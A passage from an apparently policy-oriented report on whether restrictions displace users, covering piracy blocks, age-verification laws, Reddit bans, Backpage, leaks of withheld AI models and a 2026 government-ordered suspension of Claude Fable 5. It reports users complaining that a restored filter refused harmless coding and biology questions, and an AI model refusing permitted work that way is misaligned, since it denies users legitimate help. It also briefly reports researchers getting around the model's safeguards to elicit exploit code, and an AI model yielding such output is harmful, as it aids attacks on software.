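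Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of switching. Someone who loses one favourite site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens has to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk downloading malware, so a subscription may look easier. The study found evidence that the effort of searching and learning mattered, though the larger blocks might also have persuaded people that the authorities were serious.

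Legal alternatives to piracy changed between 2012 and 2014, along with the number of blocked sites. Netflix had reached the UK only in January 2012, so people who lost their piracy sites later had a better-established legal service to turn to. The data for the first two rounds of blocking were monthly totals for ten groups of users, which makes those results less certain than the 2014 ones. Use of other piracy sites was already falling a little faster among heavy users before the 2014 block, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the block's effect on that use.

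Earlier studies suggest that the effect of an enforcement action also depends on whether it removes the files or only a path to them. Sales of blockbuster films rose after the authorities shut Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. Kino.to, a popular German site, only collected links to films stored elsewhere. Its closure did not reduce piracy, and new link sites soon replaced it.

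### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023, Louisiana became the first US state to require pornography sites to verify that their visitors are adults, for example with a government ID. By January 2026, 25 states had active age-verification laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors, including adults, in almost all of these states. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, continued to operate as before.

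In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to estimate the effects of age-verification laws. They combined data from states without such laws to model what searches in the affected states would otherwise have looked like, and they published their hypotheses before running the main analysis. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 per cent lower than the model predicted. Searches were 48.1 per cent higher for XVideos, 23.6 per cent higher for VPNs and 4.3 per cent higher for the word "porn". The results held up under many other reasonable choices of method.

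Google scales each search term to its own peak, so a 48 per cent rise for one site may be many fewer searches than a 51 per cent fall for another. The first two figures therefore cannot show near-complete displacement, although they look like it. A search for a VPN also does not show that anyone used one. The study is good evidence of which way people moved but weaker evidence of how many did.

Browsing records give a better answer. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used a panel of about 550,000 Americans who had let the company Comscore track their computers and phones. Comscore knows where each panel member lives, so the records include visits made through a VPN and assign them to the right state. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 biggest pornography sites before the restrictions:

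- about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws, and nothing interrupted them
- about 30 continued on the restricted sites, probably through VPNs
- about 10 moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws
- about 10 ended.

About 79 per cent of the time that the restrictions affected therefore continued by another route. By the break-even formula, with no warning value, a rule with this displacement rate raises harm if an hour by the new route is more than about 1.27 times as harmful as an hour by the old one. People who reached Pornhub through a VPN saw the same site as before, so their harm per hour may not have changed much. For people who switched to another site, it may have been higher or lower.

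Even users who stayed with Pornhub became harder to observe. A site that locates visitors by their internet address would count a VPN user in Texas as being in another state or country. Anyone relying on such counts would have thought that visits from the blocked states had almost stopped, when the panel's time on Pornhub had fallen by only 54 per cent.

Brown and colleagues' data exclude private browsing modes, which many people use for pornography, and 87 per cent of the devices were desktop computers, although most viewing happens on phones. They inferred the VPN share from continued visits to a blocked site, because the records do not show when someone was using a VPN. Most importantly, the panel contains only adults, while the laws are meant to protect children. The results give conflicting hints about teenagers. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently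 because more of them used VPNs, but households with children cut it more than households without.

The records also stop at the end of 2024, and the laws have become harder to ignore since then. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025, and Florida has sued the owners of the Czech sites. VPNs remain a weak point in enforcement. XBIZ's *Aylo Defeats Indiana Lawsuit Over VPN Use to Bypass Age Verification* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Indiana judge dismissed the state's claim that Pornhub's owner broke the law by failing to stop VPN users.

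A similar age-check rule took effect across the whole of the UK in July 2025. A year later, all ten of the most popular pornography sites and most of the top 100 had complied, according to *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of a report by the communications regulator, Ofcom. British users therefore had no equally famous site to switch to that ignored the rule. BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reports the company's figure alongside Google data showing that searches for the site fell by almost half, and an Ofcom finding that visits to pornography sites in general had also fallen. Again, some of the missing visitors may have turned on a VPN.

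In a survey of 1,397 British pornography users for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), 45 per cent said they had visited a site without age checks. That share includes anyone who visited even once, so it does not show how much viewing moved to those sites.

Ofcom says in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* that it will focus enforcement on pornography sites that are gaining users because they do not check ages. Google and Bing have also agreed to explore ways of making such sites harder to find. If Danaher and colleagues are right about the effort of switching, this could reduce how many users switch to them, even though the sites stay online.

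### Communities that Reddit restricted or banned

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved to their own websites from Reddit, a discussion site made up of volunteer-run communities. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and society for their lack of relationships, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump supporters, from posting. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

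| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted on Reddit, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People who posted on the new site, after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Average posts per person, before | 37 | 20 |
| Average posts per person, after | 73 | 181 |

Most people did not follow their community to its new site. Posts per person rose sharply after the move, mainly because casual members dropped out. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels who used the same name on both sites. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted less after moving.

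The effect on the total number of posts depends on the comparison. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that daily posts dropped at the time of the move by 55 per cent of their earlier average for the Trump community and by 73 per cent for the incel one. But over the full 120 days, the Trump community's total posts fell by only about 10 per cent, from 2.95 million to 2.67 million, and the incel community's rose by about 15 per cent, from 358,000 to 411,000. The incel forum had been growing quickly before the ban, so the statistical model compares the new site with the level the forum would probably have reached, not with its past average. The Trump community's posting also jumped after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, late in the study period.

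Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also used software to score how abusive the posts were. They looked at the Trump community's posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists. The share of these that scored as toxic jumped by 42 per cent of its earlier average after the move, then drifted down. The incel community showed no significant change. It is unclear whether the Trump community produced more abuse in total. If toxicity rose equally in all its posts, the 55 per cent drop in posting would mean about a third fewer toxic posts a day just after the move, but the totals for the whole period could mean slightly more.

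Banning a community can also improve behaviour elsewhere on the site, which is an example of diffusion of benefits. Studies of Reddit's 2015 bans, summarised by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, found that members of the banned communities who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech afterwards.

Leaders organised both communities' moves to public websites, where researchers could copy every post. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose these communities partly for that reason, and note that members scattered across private channels on an app such as Telegram would have been much harder to study. Research on displacement therefore tends to cover the cases in which observers lost the least visibility.

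### Backpage and FOSTA

The best evidence on lost visibility comes from the online sex trade. Until 2018 its largest American marketplace was Backpage, a classified advertising website. Most of its ads were for adults selling sex, which is illegal in nearly all of the United States, but traffickers also used the site to sell children and coerced adults. Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018. Five days later, a law known as FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with heavier penalties for operators who recklessly disregarded sex trafficking.

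Congress required its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, to report on the law. The resulting report, *Sex Trafficking* (2021), found that many operators moved their web servers and domain registrations abroad, mostly to Europe, to avoid American prosecution. Advertisers and buyers spread across many sites, and none became dominant nationwide. More of them used "hobby boards", where buyers review people who sell sex, and "sugar dating" sites, which present the exchange as a relationship. Advertising sites filled with spam and scams, possibly because the new operators could not attract or afford staff to screen advertisements as Backpage had.

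According to a 2019 FBI document that GAO cites, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators fell significantly after the seizure of Backpage. FBI officials said this was mainly because they had known how Backpage worked and the company had generally answered legal requests for information. Operators abroad may ignore such requests, and getting records through a foreign government can take months or years. Shell companies, foreign bank accounts and a wider range of payment methods also made it harder to trace who ran a site.

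GAO could not separate the effects of the seizure and the law because they came five days apart. The seizure probably explains the loss of records, since it closed the company that had been supplying them, while fear of prosecution explains the moves abroad. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's new offence. They told GAO that the law was still new and that older laws on racketeering and money laundering worked well.

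This evidence shows that investigators could see less, but not whether more people were trafficked. GAO gives no number for the decline in identified victims, and the officials who described it had an interest in keeping a useful source. Court cases do not settle the question either, because federal prosecutors had been bringing fewer trafficking cases since 2015 for other reasons. Backpage also made the trade easier, and prosecutors charged its operators with crimes. Leaving the site open would have kept its records useful as a warning, but it would also have allowed whatever trafficking the site made possible to continue.

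In the Hansa operation, Dutch police avoided this choice for a few weeks by running a drug market themselves. When American authorities closed Backpage, they had no similar arrangement to track where its users went.

### Why some users moved and others stopped

| Case | What the restriction covered | Easiest alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | One site | Other piracy sites | Users moved; no lasting rise in paid viewing |
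| UK piracy blocks, 2013 and 2014 | 19 sites, then 53 more | Paid streaming | Some users began to pay |
| US age-check laws | Half the states; large sites ignored the law | A VPN or a Czech site | About 79% of affected viewing time continued |
| Reddit communities | One community at a time | A new site that its leaders had set up | Half or more of the members stopped posting |
| Backpage and FOSTA | The largest site, then all US operators | Smaller and foreign sites | Unknown share moved; evidence became harder to get |

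Displacement was greatest where users already knew of a close substitute and could reach it with almost no effort. A VPN takes minutes to install, and XVideos was already one of the most visited websites in the country. The 2014 piracy blocks worked better because they removed many familiar sites at once and users had an attractive legal service available. Like the block on The Pirate Bay, Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT covered only one service and left others available.

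People also found communities harder to replace than files. A pirated film is just as good on another site, but a forum is less useful when most of its members are missing. The Reddit communities lost at least half of the people who posted, even though they had prepared new sites with their leaders' support.

Model-sharing sites have features of both. For someone who wants a particular model, Hugging Face is like a piracy site, because an identical copy from anywhere else works as well. If one site removes a model, as Hugging Face sometimes does, users may find it on another within minutes. A rule that covered all the large platforms would be more like the later piracy blocks, which supports MacCarthy's argument that ordinary users would not follow a banned model underground. But many pirates who gave up could watch similar films on Netflix. People who want a model without safeguards might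 not accept one with them, so a larger share of them might keep looking.

A viewer in Texas needs a VPN for each visit to a blocked site, but someone downloading a model has to get around a block only once. Blocking downloads would therefore work best before many people have copies.

People who make fine-tunes may be easier to discourage than people who use them. Many makers publish free work for an audience, and a hidden site offers fewer users and less feedback. If these makers behave like the casual Reddit members, a ban could reduce the number of new fine-tunes more than the use of existing ones. It would have less effect on people who make models for private use or for sale.

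The Backpage case is the closest parallel for the risk of losing evidence. A large model-sharing company subject to American or European law can answer a court order about who uploaded a file, and it can warn others when it finds a dangerous one. A foreign site that exists to host banned models has little reason to do either. Researchers would also have trouble measuring the move to such sites. A browsing panel could record visits to them, but a model running on someone's own computer produces no web traffic.

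## Cases of leaked AI models and leaked cyber tools

Some developers keep a model's weights private or share them with only a few people, but the weights sometimes leak anyway. If release rules make developers more reluctant to publish weights, more models will depend on these restrictions.

### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI, a subscription service run by the American company Anlatan, offers AI tools that write stories and draw anime-style pictures. Its image generator, which made pictures from subscribers' text descriptions, launched in early October 2022. The company intended to keep the model's weights private, but within about a week someone had broken into its systems and copies of the weights were spreading over BitTorrent.

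NovelAI announced the breach, and Anlatan sent takedown notices. On 12 November, Anlatan told Google that a notebook, a web page that runs code on Google's computers, was distributing the leaked files. A critic of Anything v3.0, a free image model that became popular that winter, later copied this notice into a post on the model's Hugging Face page titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. The title alleges copyright infringement, but the notice was about the notebook, not Anything v3.0.

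Many users nonetheless believed that Anything v3.0 contained NovelAI's weights. Anyone can blend two image models of the same design by averaging their weights, and the maker of a blend does not have to disclose which models they used. Users looked for evidence with the "Hello Asuka" test, which compares the picture a model generates from a fixed description and settings with the one NovelAI's model generates. People first used the test to check that a leaked copy was working properly, and critics later used it to look for traces of the leaked model in others.

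People then blended Anything v3.0 into other models, so someone downloading an animation model in 2023 could easily have received part of NovelAI's model without knowing it. Outsiders could examine all the files but had no reliable record of where they came from. Anlatan could ask a website to remove an exact copy, but it was much harder to show that a blend contained its work.

### Meta's LLaMA

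Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta offered the models to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta told applicants it would decide case by case. In July, Meta announced that it had received more than 100,000 requests, but that total includes requests made after the leak and does not show how many were approved.

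The limit held for a week before someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users then put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and one person filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the link to the leaked files. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, an extract from a Vice article, describes this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

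Meta also sent takedown requests. After Meta (2023) complained to GitHub on 20 March, GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, or project folders. The response was smaller than it looks, because one repository held a small program for downloading the weights and the others were copies of it. People were sharing the weights over BitTorrent, so the files stayed available, as with the closure of the German film site Kino.to.

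On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its practices now that anyone could get the model (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). In a statement from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), they called the vetting minimal and complained that people could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight".

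Six weeks after the letter, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The leak may have encouraged this by showing how many developers wanted to build on Meta's models, but some of the company's senior researchers already favoured openness. Meta also published each later main Llama generation openly. Llama 3.1 405B also leaked, in July 2024, but only a day before Meta published it.

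### Mistral's "Miqu"

In late January 2024, an anonymous account posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face without a paper, training details or a developer's name. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's hosted models, and some suspected the company of leaking it on purpose, since Mistral often released models with little explanation.

A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the first stage of training in late September 2023, so access was limited to those customers for four months at most. Mistral did not name the customers or say how many there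 were.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were rounded to shorter numbers so that the model needed less memory. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise its file. Mensch left a comment on the model's Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not publicly demand that the site remove it.

Mensch called Miqu an old model, but it was among the best that people could run themselves at the time. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests by enthusiasts, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model. In one test, only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better. A few days of informal tests can't establish a ranking, but they show that a customer's outdated copy can still be worth leaking.

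### Anthropic's Mythos

The three earlier cases involved files that anyone could copy. In April 2026, a group of outsiders instead used a model whose files stayed with the provider. Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, early that month and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

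Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day of the announcement. They had gained access through one of Anthropic's outside contractors. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they still had access when the story broke. The group was interested in unreleased models and, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

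Anthropic told Euronews (2026) that it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems or extended beyond the contractor's environment. Because the weights had not leaked, the company could still cut off the group's access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. Outsiders learned less than they had from the earlier leaks because they had no file to examine and relied on one anonymous source, the documents that person showed Bloomberg, and the company's statement. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before the press did.

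David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, so a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also thought that China must already have the model if hobbyists did. Access by hobbyists doesn't prove that China has it, although it is reasonable to suspect that a determined state would do at least as well as a few enthusiasts. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that, before the June export directive, US officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of getting around the safeguards on a later Mythos-class model. Semafor did not know what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

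After the incident, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50 or so with access. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10 per cent with 1,000 people and 39 per cent with 5,000.

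### Other losses in 2026

Several other leaks from AI companies in 2026 mostly involved material other than model weights. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported in March that documents describing Mythos had been in a publicly accessible data store. A few days later, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), a packaging mistake led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In May, hackers took 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to publish them unless someone bought them. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) adds that Mistral found no effect on its core systems or user data.

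These losses are less serious than a leak of finished weights, which need no further training. Distillation may be more serious, although it involves no stolen files. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September three US agencies accused six AI firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The agencies consider these cases a major loss, but a list of leaked weights would not include them.

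### The National Security Agency's hacking tools

The best-known case of a withheld capability leaking and doing great damage involves cyber tools rather than AI. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools the NSA had built to spy on foreign computers. Only NSA staff and contractors with clearance were meant to have them, and the agency has not said how many people that was. On 14 April 2017 the group published its most damaging batch, which included EternalBlue, a tool that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over other computers on a network.

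Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years without reporting the flaw it exploited to Microsoft. The agency warned the company only after learning that someone had taken the tool. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, but many organisations were slow to install the fix.

On 12 May, 28 days after the publication, someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. It locked files and demanded payment to restore them. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The NHS estimated that trusts cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed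 North Korea. In June another attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

Microsoft had a warning, but the owners of vulnerable computers had only 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry, and for the first month they had no public evidence that a working attack existed. If the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, Microsoft would probably have removed it from later versions of Windows, and far fewer computers would have been open to attack in 2017. The agency would also have lost a source of intelligence whose value outsiders cannot judge. In November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies follow when deciding whether to report such flaws or keep them secret.

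Publication did let security companies study the tools and look for traces of earlier use. In 2019 Symantec, one of these companies, reported that a hacking group that other researchers link to China had been using versions of NSA tools since at least March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers first appeared. The tools were therefore no longer secret by the time of the public leak, but the public didn't know this and, as far as anyone knows, neither did the agency.

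EternalBlue depended on a single flaw, so it was useless against any computer with the fix. An AI model that can find new flaws would stay dangerous after the first ones it found had been fixed. A leak of Mythos's weights could therefore do harm for longer, although defenders with the same model could also keep looking for flaws.

### Whether limited release only postpones open release

Critics argue that limited release delays open release and then gives the public a worse version, without documentation or safeguards. The cases support parts of this argument.

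Limiting LLaMA to researchers achieved almost nothing, because the model leaked after a week, which is too short for anyone to prepare. The leak removed the application form and the ban on commercial use. It did not remove documentation, since Meta's public paper had already described the training data and reported tests for bias and toxic language. It also removed no safeguards from the model, because the researchers' version had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama 2 did include more safeguards than the leaked model, because Meta published a chat version trained to refuse such requests alongside the plain one.

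The complaint about documentation applies much better to Miqu. For several days, nobody outside Mistral and its customers could be sure who had made the model or what it was based on. The loss of information lasted longer with NovelAI because people who blended its leaked weights into new models had a legal reason not to mention it.

With Mythos, the wider release was the safer version, at least in design. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but extra safeguards. Anthropic has not opened up the restricted line in the same way. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, access to Mythos 5.1 remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

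Withholding a model can also stop being effective without a leak, if others build a similar one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. By August two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published a similar model, and OpenAI released the withheld version in November.

Delay can help a lot if people use the time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla had fixed 271 in its Firefox browser by late April. The unauthorised users had the model throughout those weeks, but they apparently did no harm with it, so the defenders still benefited. Anthropic also admitted that people could not check, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. The NSA had a much longer head start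 but did nothing to protect Windows users from this flaw until the theft.

### How often withheld models leak

Judging limited release only by the LLaMA and Miqu leaks overstates how often it fails, because people notice leaks but may not even know that a secret model exists. Vice noted in 2023 that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models private and let customers use them only through a website or an API. No public copy of the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4 has appeared, although millions of people have used these models.

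Meta's and Mistral's models leaked after the companies gave the weights to outsiders, any of whom could copy them, while OpenAI's ordinary customers never had GPT-4's files. NovelAI's weights leaked even though it kept them to itself, but it was a small company with little reason to expect an intruder in its first week. Hosted models seem to leak less often than models whose developers send out copies, though there are too few known cases to say how much less.

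To estimate a leak rate, researchers would need a list of every model that developers withheld, including those they never announced. For each one, they would need to know:

- when the developer finished it, and when it published, deleted or lost control of it
- whether outsiders held copies of the weights or only had hosted access
- roughly how many people could reach it
- whether anyone got it without permission, including cases that the developer kept quiet.

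The natural unit for measuring leak rates is the model-year, meaning one model withheld for one year. Three models' weights leaked between 2022 and 2024 (NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu), not counting copies that leaked shortly before a planned release. The table shows the yearly leak rate that three leaks would imply for different totals of model-years. The range covers the yearly rates reasonably consistent with three leaks, if leaks happen independently and at a constant rate.

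| Model-years withheld | Leaks per 100 model-years | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 to 29 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.6 to 9 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.2 to 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.9 |

Even with an exact count of 100 model-years, the yearly leak rate would be uncertain by a factor of about 14. If the true rate were 5 per cent, researchers would need about 300 model-years, with around 15 leaks, to estimate it to within 2.5 percentage points. They would need that many for each kind of access, because combining models kept on a company's own servers with models sent to hundreds of laboratories would give an average that was accurate for neither group. They would need about 300 model-years without a leak to be fairly confident that a group's rate was below 1 per cent.

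In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private list of more than 200 software flaws that their finders had kept secret, along with programs for exploiting them. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws within a year. They could calculate this rate only because the list included flaws that nobody else had found. The rate measures rediscovery, not theft, so it is not a leak rate for AI models.

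Public catalogues of AI models include many hosted models but omit those that companies never announce. Laws do not yet provide the missing data. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so other thefts could go unreported. The outside auditors that companies promised under the White House accord could collect this data, since they might see both the unreleased models and the security records, but the accord does not include this task.

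The estimated leak rate would fall if withheld models were counted more completely and rise if thefts were. Someone who posts a model on 4chan wants people to know about it, while a spy or a competitor wants to keep the theft secret. The NSA case suggests that the uncounted thefts may matter more than the known ones, because the people who keep a stolen capability to themselves are often those best able to use it.

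## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and other cut-offs of hosted AI

In June 2026 a government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, and within hours Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Its customers could still use many other AI models, and some of their traffic passed through a service with public usage figures, so the case gives some early evidence of where people go when a government cuts off a hosted model.

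### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received an export control directive covering both models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the directive required the company to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own foreign employees.

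Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Willison's (2026) blog post, also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The greeting failed at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived, and the error message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model.

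The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the finding was minor, but if its report is accurate, the order removed a capability that people could still get from other models.

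More than a hundred executives from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

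On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls stayed in place for everyone else. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. These two dates come from Anthropic's own notices; some accounts put each step a day or two later. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer.

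The public had Fable 5 for a little over three days, then lost it for about 18 days. The restored version had a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also stops harmless programming requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports user complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

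The government also gained more information about the people who stayed. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

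### What happened on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. *Quantitative Analysis*, a post on an independent blog, used OpenRouter's data to estimate each company's share of the traffic in June. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 to 17.6 per cent, while that of the Chinese company Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, rose from nothing to 6.7 per cent. The post concludes that GLM had taken most of the share Anthropic lost.

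| Week in June | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM) | DeepSeek | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before release) | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 12.0% |
| 9–15 (release and shutdown) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 15.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 11.6% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 11.3% |

Anthropic's decline on OpenRouter looks smaller in tokens than in percentage share. Its weekly traffic fell about 5 per cent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's release to 5.63 trillion in the last full week of the shutdown. That was still more than in the week before the release, when its traffic was about 4.6 trillion tokens, calculated from its share. MiniMax, a Chinese company under no government order, lost 4.3 percentage points of share between the second and fourth weeks, while Anthropic lost 3.1.

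GLM's starting share of zero is also wrong. The post's daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, but the weekly shares match the traffic of the new GLM-5.2 alone. With both models included, Z.ai's share rose from about 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

In the three days after the shutdown, daily GLM traffic was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its earlier average, although two of those days were a weekend. It then rose to 262 billion on Tuesday 16 June and 600 billion on Wednesday, as Z.ai launched GLM-5.2. If people had been leaving Fable 5 for whatever GLM model was available, the increase should have started earlier.

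GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than Fable 5. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives its price as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, against $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, also mentions that the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

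New Chinese models can also gain users quickly without a shutdown. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled about a trillion tokens in the 24 hours after its release in September, or 5 or 6 per cent of OpenRouter's daily traffic. GLM-5.2 settled at a similar share. Some of the DeepSeek traffic must have come from people replacing an older DeepSeek model, so the two launches are only roughly comparable.

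The figures allow a rough upper estimate of how much the shutdown contributed to the growth in GLM traffic. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 per cent share, it would have handled about a trillion more tokens in the last full week of June than it did. GLM traffic grew by about 1.9 trillion tokens over the same two weeks, so even if every missing token had gone to GLM, the shutdown would explain only about half of the growth. With Anthropic's pre-release share of 19.1 per cent as the baseline, the shutdown would explain about a quarter.

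The shutdown may still have helped Z.ai. When it announced GLM-5.2, the company pointed to models that could "suddenly become unavailable", and its shares rose more than 30 per cent that Monday, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). An open-weight model is more attractive to a business that has just seen a government remove a closed one. But weekly totals for whole companies cannot separate that effect from those of GLM-5.2's price and quality.

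#### Before June and after July

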